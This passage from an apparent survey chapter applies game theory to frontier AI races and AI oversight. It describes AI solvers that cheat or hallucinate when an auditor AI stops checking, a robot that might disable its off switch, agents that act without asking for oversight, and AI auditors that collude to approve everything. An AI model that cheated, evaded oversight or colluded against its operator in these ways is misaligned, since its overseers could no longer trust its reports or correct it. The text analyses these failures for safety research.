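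In the next case, one firm has a small lead, with its capability at the threshold of 0.20 and its rival's at 0.10. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays level until then, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's takes away. If both firms then race, the leader earns 0.3396 over the whole course. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it should not slow down for this rival.

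If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.3699, and the leader should slow down. A leader choosing only between slowing at once and racing for ever should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least about 17 per cent likely to pace. That threshold is low, but it depends on the hazard. If the effective hazard were 0.6, racing would be worth 0.3846, and this leader would rather race than wait even for a rival that was certain to pace. Two tied firms could still pace at that hazard, so a lead can prevent an arrangement that would otherwise be possible.

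Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium survives even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Better safety research alone therefore does not solve the selection problem in this model.

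The pacing and racing strategies described so far depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until either departs from pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is subgame-perfect exactly when both firms prefer it to joint racing. The cap makes the threat to race credible, since a firm in greater danger might not carry it out. In some cases, another equilibrium gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing by having them take turns advancing into danger, so the arrangement that is best for the firms is not the safest.

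### Progress that rivals cannot see

Both firms in that game see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a developer can use a model internally for some time before releasing it. In another version of the game, a new capability becomes visible, earns profit and creates risk only after a lag. A firm that starts racing can therefore continue for the whole lag before its rival responds, and the lead it builds is permanent.

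With the same values of α, β, r and g, and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. A firm that breaks away gets 0.3448 if its rival notices at once, but 0.41 if the rival takes one unit of time to notice. The two options are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium at longer lags, because punishment then comes too late to cancel the gain from breaking away, even though the firms' motives are the same. Fudenberg and Koh show that below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and that at or above the upper cutoff, it survives every lag.

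They conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. The evaluator would have to tell rivals or the public how capable the unreleased systems are. An evaluator that checked safety practices and kept the results confidential would not shorten the lag.

### What other race models add

Formal work on AI races began with simpler games. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled developers who each decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A prize for finishing first can reduce safety in this model, but developers cannot watch or punish one another because they decide only once.

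Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals also slow down, and all of them can end up better off.

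In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), one lab's restraint achieves less. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. If one lab cuts its share slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large relative to what every surviving lab keeps anyway. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times as large; below that, the rivals speed up. In Gan's baseline, three racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The racing figures are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the value of arriving early so that racing labs would devote half their compute to research. The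 comparison therefore illustrates a mechanism and does not forecast the size of the effect. Gan's labs also cannot change course during the race, so the model excludes the punishments that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines monitoring. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and only advancing the frontier is dangerous. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if its rival had already stopped at the same level, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. This restraint can fail if news of a stop arrives slowly. In one numerical example, racing for ever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

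Faster news can also do harm when firms distrust each other. If each thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, it can keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster news shortens that wait, which makes waiting more attractive. In another example, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. With an average delay above roughly 2.3 units, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, but so is racing for ever. With a delay between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter still. These results differ from those of the pacing model partly because a firm that has stopped cannot resume, so it cannot punish a rival that carries on.

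States may face the same choices as firms. In a 2025 study for RAND, an American policy research organization, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the race between the United States and China. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), their model starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is a stable equilibrium, once the expected cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan concludes instead that if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, its cost appears in the payoffs from both deploying first and waiting, so it cancels out and deters neither side.

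The table with c shows how both results can hold. If B is certain to rush, A gets 1 − c from rushing and −c from testing, so rushing is better whatever the value of c. If B is certain to test, A gets 4 − c from rushing and 3 from testing, so testing is better when c is greater than 1. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default, while the RAND model describes the choice before the race begins. In this table, a larger shared catastrophe never removes the equilibrium in which both rush, but it lowers the probability of B testing above which A does better by testing, from 2/3 when c is 1.5 to 1/10 when c is 10.

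Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the two countries by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Subgame perfection is the right test for such proposals. A threat passes this test only if attacking would still serve the attacker's interests after the rival had broken the deal, even allowing for any retaliation.

### An experiment with human players

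In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

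A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race if they had played Unsafe in any round. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability, p, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

If players could only choose Safe every time or Unsafe every time, their expected points over nine rounds would be as follows.

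| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), that is, when p is at least 0.515. Mutual unsafety is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, that is, when p is at most 0.921. The groups facing 60 and 90 per cent were therefore both in the range where both are equilibria. In the 10 per cent group, two unsafe players expect 61.2 points each and two safe players 59, so both players expect to do better if both race than if both play safe.

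Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play safer in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 per cent of the time. The researchers had also preregistered the hypothesis that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices, but it did not.

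These results are evidence against using risk dominance to predict behaviour. Under the payoffs in the table, a player facing a 60 per cent maximum should play Safe only if at least 68 per cent confident that the rival will too. When the maximum is 90 per cent, 3 per cent confidence is enough, yet the two groups behaved alike. Adding strategies that copy the rival's last move does not fix the prediction. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, while at 60 per cent the equilibrium strategies start Unsafe.

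The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses, in which the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment is also a poor guide to a race in which a catastrophe would harm everyone, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

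### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma make several claims at once, and the evidence for them differs.

They claim that a developer would still gain by racing if its rival held back. This is true if the lead is worth more to the developer than avoiding the extra risk of disaster. Both the RAND model and the case for calling the race a coordination game depend on this premise. The comparison rests on the developer's own estimate of the risk and its own losses. If its leaders think disaster is unlikely, or count only lost profits, the premise can hold even when racing is a very bad bet for the public.

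They also claim that a developer does better to race if its rival is racing. Supporters of the coordination view usually accept this, because a coordination game requires it too. The claim fails if a second racer adds enough danger. In the table with c, if a second rushed release adds a quarter as much danger as the first, rushing is no longer the best response to rushing once c exceeds 4, and testing becomes dominant. Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff marks a similar change.

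A dilemma also requires both developers to prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, firms prefer to race, and any harm falls on other people. Some developers say they prefer restraint. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in both prefer joint restraint. Neither man said what he would do if his rivals paused and his own company remained free to continue, which is what distinguishes the two games.

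The last claim is that neither developer can respond to the other's choice in time. If developers can see each other's progress and react, even a prisoner's dilemma becomes a repeated game in which restraint can be an equilibrium. The race then becomes a coordination problem, even though the value of a lead and the harm from a disaster haven't changed. It moves back toward a dilemma if capabilities are hidden or if one developer can win suddenly and decisively.

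Two separate arguments therefore support the coordination view, one from fear of disaster and one from the ability to respond, and either is enough. Neither implies that developers will hold back, because if racing is also an equilibrium, a developer that expects its rivals to race has good reason to race too.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people had already signed a July statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits.

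The value of such endorsements depends on which game the developers are playing. A pledge to slow down changes nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game it can lead each developer to expect restraint from the others, which gives it a reason to hold back too. However, even a developer that plans to race benefits when its rivals slow down, so a developer's public support for slowing down is weak evidence of what it will do.

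In response, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. More safety work can even lead labs to go faster. When Gan raises the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs increase the share they use for research from 50 per cent to the entire remaining 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but it would fall to about 4 per cent if the labs also coordinated their speed.

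Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model leaves more room for a voluntary accord, because firms in the middle zone can hold one another to a safe pace without outside penalties. They would still have to agree on that pace, and each would have to detect quickly when another exceeded it. Audits could help with detection if they disclosed the capabilities of unreleased models to the other signatories.

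## Oversight as an inspection game, and the value of commitment

An audit deters misconduct only if somebody carries it out, but an auditor who keeps finding nothing wrong has little reason to keep checking. Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game, in which one player complies with a rule or breaks it, and the other checks or skips the check to save resources. Melvin Dresher analysed inspections under arms control agreements this way in 1962. The same structure appears when one AI system checks another's work.

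### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies two AI models that train together. A solver answers a question and either does what its user wants or cheats, for instance by guessing confidently when it should admit that it does not know. An auditor decides whether to send the answer for a thorough review, which reveals the truth. The payoffs are training rewards, so a model "gains" from an action only in the sense that training makes the action more likely.

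| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward if its answer passes review or nobody reviews it | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if a review finds that it cheated | −1 |
| Ω | Solver's extra gain from cheating | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a cheat | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's penalty for sending a compliant answer to review | 0.6 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any review | 0.2 |

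The game includes the extra gain Ω because ordinary training can favour misconduct. For example, people who rate answers may prefer a plausible wrong answer to an honest refusal. The payoffs below use these invented values and list the solver's payoff first.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver complies | 1, −0.8 | 1, 0 |
| Solver cheats | −0.5, 0.8 | 1.5, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the solver complies, the auditor saves 0.8 by not checking. If the auditor does not check, the solver gains 0.5 by cheating. Once the solver cheats, checking earns the auditor 0.8, and once the auditor checks, the solver does better by complying.

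The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. If the solver complies with probability p, checking earns the auditor 0.8(1 − p) − 0.8p, which equals the zero from not checking when p is 1/2. If the auditor checks with probability q, cheating earns the solver 1.5 − 2q, which equals the 1 from complying when q is 1/4. In general,

`compliance = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)`

`audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)`

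As in Hillas and Kohlberg's game, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. The penalty gap, r_A − r_M, appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If the designer makes the penalty harsher by doubling the gap from 2 to 4, auditing falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent and compliance stays at 50 per cent. This halves the cost of auditing, but the share of the user's answers in which the solver cheats and nobody checks rises from 37.5 to about 44 per cent.

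The designer has to change the auditor's payoffs to raise compliance. Doubling the reward for a catch to 2 raises compliance to 69 per cent. Compliance cannot reach 100 per cent in this version of the game as long as checking a compliant answer lowers the auditor's payoff.

If the reviewer makes mistakes, full compliance with constant auditing can be an equilibrium. Suppose the reviewer wrongly condemns 10 per cent of the answers from a fully compliant solver. The auditor collects the reward for catching cheating on each of those answers, so a large enough reward makes it worth auditing every answer. With the other values above, the reward would have to exceed 7.4, and the penalty gap would have to be large enough to deter cheating despite the reviewer's mistakes. The auditor would then earn all its rewards from false accusations, and the user would pay for a review of every answer.

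### The paradox of penalties

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived the same result for drivers and traffic police. He argued that police who see everyone obeying the speed limit will spend less time enforcing it, so the chance of being caught depends on how drivers behave. Economists who followed Gary Becker's 1968 work had assumed that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment, and concluded that higher penalties meant less crime. Tsebelis objected that they treated the chance of punishment as fixed, like the chance of rain. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

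In Tsebelis's game between drivers and police, a higher fine doesn't change the rate of speeding at equilibrium, but the police enforce the limit less. Rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect. Tsebelis extended the argument to regulators inspecting firms and to managers supervising staff, where harsher penalties let the managers monitor less. He accepted that a higher fine can reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust.

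Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, wrote that Tsebelis's general case for game theory had held up against the commentary on it, but they were among those who questioned his claim about penalties. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered critics with two more models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more strategies, and reached the same conclusion.

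In the solver-auditor example, the claim depends on two assumptions. First, the penalty must already be large enough to deter a solver that expects a check. If the gap is only 0.4, cheating pays even when the auditor checks every answer, so the solver always cheats and the auditor always checks. Raising the gap above 0.5 lifts compliance from zero to 50 per cent, and further increases have no effect. Second, the auditor's payoffs must stay the same when the penalty changes. If the auditor keeps part of each fine, a higher fine raises r_catch and therefore compliance. If it worries more about false accusations when the punishment is severe, r_fp rises and compliance falls.

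The evidence from human behaviour supports only part of the prediction. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because failing to confirm an effect does not show that there is none. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues summarize, people did inspect less when punishments were higher. But offenders responded to penalties more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, so harsher penalties may deter more than the theory implies.

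### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues reject choosing rewards to produce a desired combination of compliance and auditing, although the formulas seem to allow almost any combination, because the mixed equilibrium is in general "not a stable attractor". Two models that keep adjusting to each other may circle it without settling, and there may be no setting of their weights that produces the required probabilities. Full compliance with no auditing, the outcome a user would like best, is an equilibrium only if Ω is zero.

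They propose changing the rewards during training. AI models learn gradually, so a compliant solver does not start cheating as soon as the auditor becomes lax. A controller can use that delay to switch to rewards that push the pair back toward compliance. It judges the results by a separate measure of what the user values. In the experiments, a correct answer that the auditor left alone was worth 1, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1.

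Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on programming tasks. The solver and the auditor began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for writing code. The solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor either wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was correct. Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the controller picked one of eight reward tables, trained both models on it and measured the result. It favoured tables that had scored well recently, while still trying those whose scores were still uncertain.

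They compared this with three baselines. The "fixed-default" baseline kept one of the eight tables throughout, "fixed-binary" used only rewards of 0 and 1 and gave nothing for abstaining, and "solver-only" had no trained auditor. The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver attempted the task and got it wrong. With changing rewards, the rate on held-out tasks fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. It ended at 59.8 per cent with fixed-default, 60.8 with fixed-binary and 62.2 with solver-only, so changing the rewards gave a rate 52 per cent lower than the best baseline. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, the rate with changing rewards was 56.75 per cent, 32 per cent lower than fixed-binary's 84 per cent.

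Much of this improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer tasks overall than the fixed-binary one, and it scored lower on the user's measure than the original model. When the researchers forced it to attempt every task, it failed 85 per cent of them, about the same as the original model's hallucination rate. It was good at choosing which tasks to decline, since it failed 99 per cent of those when forced to answer. But a model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing everything. A solver-only model given a reward of 0.1 for abstaining did so on 97.5 per cent of held-out samples and hallucinated on 1 per cent.

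The failure of the fixed-default baseline is the clearest sign of the incentive problem. By the 46th round, its auditor was declining to test 99.7 per cent of the time. Under the baseline's reward table, the solver received 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining, 0.1 for an error that the auditor missed and −1 for one that it caught. The solver should therefore attempt a task only if its chance of success is above 55 per cent when the auditor catches every error. If the auditor never tests, an error earns the same reward as abstaining, so the solver should always guess.

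Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor stopped checking because correct solutions became common in training. That may not be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of the samples on held-out tasks were still wrong, and an inspection game would predict that the auditor starts checking again at that error rate. Valid tests may also have been hard for the auditor to write, and the table deducted 2 for an invalid one.

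The experiments are weaker evidence that the controller chose its rewards well. Each method had only one training run. The controller used each table 8 to 11 times in 80 rounds, close to an even rotation, and its final estimates of the tables' values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. None of the baselines switched tables at random, so variety alone may have produced the improvement.

### Binding the overseer

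In the games so far, the auditor decides whether to check at the same time as the solver decides whether to cheat. If the auditor instead publicly commits to an audit rate before the solver chooses, the result is a commitment equilibrium, also known as a Stackelberg equilibrium. At a committed rate of 26 per cent, cheating earns the solver 1.5 − 0.52 = 0.98 and complying earns it 1, so it always complies. Auditing one percentage point more than in the Nash equilibrium raises compliance from 50 to 100 per cent. The average value of an answer rises from 0.03 to 0.66, using the user's values from the programming experiments and counting every check of a compliant answer as a false alarm.

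Tsebelis noticed that any enforcement rate above the equilibrium one would end violations. He argued that the police would then cut back, and so concluded that the Stackelberg outcome was the same as the ordinary equilibrium. That conclusion holds only if the police remain free to cut back, which a binding commitment prevents.

Once the solver always complies, the auditor has an incentive to cut back, because each check lowers its payoff by 0.8 and catches nothing. At a rate of 26 per cent, it loses about 0.21 per answer, which it could avoid by stopping. A solver that expects the auditor to stop will cheat, so announcing the rate without committing to it changes nothing.

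An auditor with these rewards would not want to make the promise. If it could commit to any audit rate, it would choose one just below 25 per cent, because the solver would then always cheat and the auditor would earn almost 0.2 per answer from catches. The power to commit should therefore belong to someone whom cheating harms, such as the developer or its customers, rather than to an auditor that profits from each catch.

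A binding audit rate also makes penalties deter cheating again. With a penalty gap of 4, any rate above 12.5 per cent secures full compliance. But the overseer needs a good estimate of Ω, because the solver always cheats if the rate is even slightly too low. If Ω is really 0.6, a solver facing a 26 per cent audit rate earns 1.08 by cheating and 1 by complying. A binding rate of 40 per cent would deter cheating for any Ω below 0.8. Keeping the rate at 26 per cent and doubling the penalty gap to 4 would deter it for any Ω below 1.04.

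Taking the decision away from the auditor is one way to make the commitment credible. In a protocol that Agarwal and colleagues propose but do not test, the auditor screens answers using few resources and sends suspicious ones to a judge, which may be a person or a more resource-intensive procedure. Software also sends the judge a random fraction of the answers that the auditor passed. It selects them only after the solver has answered and the auditor has decided, and hides the selection from both. The solver can then know the rate but cannot predict which answers the judge will see, and the auditor can be penalized for errors it let through.

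How much random review this requires depends on the auditor. Suppose the judge condemns 90 per cent of the bad answers it sees and 10 per cent of the good ones, with the same penalty gap of 2 and Ω of 0.5. If the auditor never flags anything, random review has to cover more than 31 per cent of answers to deter cheating. If the auditor flags 60 per cent of bad answers and 5 per cent of good ones, random review of 10 per cent is more than enough. The protocol is guaranteed to expose some errors even if the auditor is useless, but it may not deter cheating.

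Another approach is to plant violations for the auditor to find. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that an employer can keep a monitor honest by doing this occasionally. With the auditor's rewards above and a fully compliant solver, half of all answers would have to be planted cheats before checking was worthwhile for the auditor. Raising the reward for a catch to 10 reduces that share to about 7.5 per cent. Economists have also studied hiring a separate monitor with its own rewards, which can restore commitment but gives the monitor and the monitored a chance to collude.

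A commitment also has to be observable. A firm can read a published audit rule and compare it with statistics on past audits. A model in training learns the audit rate mainly from how often it is penalized, so the announced rate has to match the one it experiences. Outsiders need a way to confirm that the overseer did not skip checks. For example, the overseer could deposit a sealed list of its random draws in advance and open it afterwards.

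### When the AI shares the overseer's aims

Inspection games assume that the AI gains from cheating. Other models of oversight start from an AI that wants what its overseer wants but is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims only to maximize the human's payoff.

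The value of deferring is the expected payoff from waiting minus the best the robot could expect without asking:

`Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}`

Here E stands for an expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the formula becomes

`Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0)}`

The gain from deferring to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the action is worth 4 with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Acting at once has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1. Deferring has an expected value of 3, because the human blocks the bad case, so the gain is 2.

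The robot has less reason to defer if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, so the robot defers only when e is below 40 per cent. A more confident robot tolerates far less error. If it puts the chance of the bad case at 1 per cent instead of 25 per cent, it defers only when e is below about 2 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

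`Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)`

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is the benefit of the information in the human's choice. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human intervened at random. If the human makes no errors and U has a mean of 1, deferring increases the robot's expected payoff by about 0.40 when σ is 2 and by 0.08 when σ is 1.

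In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, not when it is as uncertain as possible. Exaggerating the uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The result assumes that the robot shares the human's aims, that the human chooses well enough, and that the robot can learn about U only through the off switch. If it could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. The first assumption can be relaxed slightly. If the robot in the example also received a private benefit b from acting, it would still defer to an error-free human as long as b was below 8, the harm that the human would prevent.

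Two later papers change the set-up. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's uncertainty as a first move by chance that sets U, which only the human observes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the robot's task. The robot should neither block the stop nor trigger it. In the original game, pressing the switch is useful to the robot because it gives information about the proposed action.

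*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to "play" (act by itself) or "ask", and a human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

Their main theorem assumes that the game has a potential function, as congestion games do. Each player's expected payoff is then a shared potential plus a part that the player's own choices cannot affect. If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the potential must have risen. The theorem also assumes that the separate part of the human's payoff does not fall when the agent asks less (the "ask-burden" assumption). Under these two assumptions, a switch to playing that benefits the agent cannot harm the human.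 The simplest way to meet both is to give the two players identical rewards, but the theorem then adds little, because anything that helps one player automatically helps the other.

Overman and Bayati study a game in which the human and the agent receive the same reward, made up of a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. The game can also have a dangerous equilibrium, for example when an unsafe action lowers both players' reward by 50, asking and overseeing each lower it by 0.1, and the agent's next action is unsafe unless the human steps in.

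| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

In this single step, it is an equilibrium for the agent to play and the human to trust, because asking is useless if the human trusts, and overseeing is useless if the agent plays. The AI race had the same selection problem, but here the players' interests are identical. The dangerous equilibrium is fragile, since the agent gains by asking if it puts the chance of oversight above 0.2 per cent. Players who start by choosing between their options at random are likely to escape it.

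This happened when Overman and Bayati trained the two players in a simulated grid with these penalties. The agent's original policy took it through patches of lava that had not been there when it was trained. The simulated human could recognize danger but only picked a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players' rate of intervention fell from about 50 to 28 per cent. They report that training also reduced safety violations in a second experiment, where an AI assistant used tools such as email and payment services. That experiment also simulated the human, using a language model, so neither shows how well people would learn the role.

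Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's private reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The grid experiment used a γ of 0.99, so a private difference of only 0.1 per step allows a loss of 40, nearly as much as the penalty for entering lava. This is a worst case, and the players still reached zero violations in a version of the grid where their costs differed. But the extra gain from cheating in the solver-auditor game is a private reward of this kind, and even a small one can add up over many steps.

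## Deviations by groups, copies and programs that read each other

An operator who doubts that a single AI auditor will do its job can send every output to two auditors and pay them when their verdicts agree. Suppose each gets 1 for agreement, 70 per cent of outputs are sound, and an honest inspection costs an auditor 0.2 and always produces the right verdict. An auditor can also approve everything without inspecting it. In each pair of payoffs, auditor A's comes first.

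| | B inspects | B approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| A approves everything | 0.7, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Two honest auditors always agree, so each gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If one stops inspecting, it agrees with its partner only on the sound outputs and gets 0.7. Honest inspection is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But two auditors that approve everything also always agree, and each gets 1. The operator then pays for verdicts that carry no information. Checking that honest inspection is a Nash equilibrium does not reveal this problem, because the check covers only changes by one player alone.

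### Pacts that hold and pacts that collapse

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, the strong Nash equilibrium. A combination of strategies passes if no group of players, of any size, can change strategies together so that every member gains while everyone outside the group keeps the same strategy. Honest inspection fails because both auditors gain 0.2 by switching together. Approving everything is a strong Nash equilibrium, since no auditor can get more than 1.

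Aumann's test can rule out too much. In the original game between two developers, mutual rushing is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not a strong equilibrium because both developers would gain by switching to testing together. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, even though each developer would break a pact to test. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a prisoner's dilemma to make the same point, that a deviation its own members would abandon should not count against an agreement.

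*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) builds this into a milder test for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within that group could gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. Mutual rushing is coalition-proof because the only pact that improves on it is not self-enforcing. Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but not the other way round.

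Honest inspection fails even the milder test, because the auditors' pact to approve everything is self-enforcing. If one auditor went back to inspecting while the other kept approving everything, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0.5.

The operator can try to break the pact with a crude form of peer scoring. Suppose a person reviews every disagreement, and an auditor gets 2 whenever it is right and its partner is wrong.

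| | B inspects | B approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.1, 0.7 |
| A approves everything | 0.7, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, inspecting now pays 0.1 more than approving, so honest inspection is the only equilibrium, and it is coalition-proof. It is still not a strong equilibrium, because both auditors would be better off if they both approved everything. The bonus has turned their game into a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means colluding against the operator. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model collusion in general as a prisoner's dilemma when each agent is tempted to report the other. Anything that helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma therefore now threatens the operator. For example, if the same two auditors work together repeatedly, a grim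 trigger sustains their collusion whenever their discount factor is at least 1/3.

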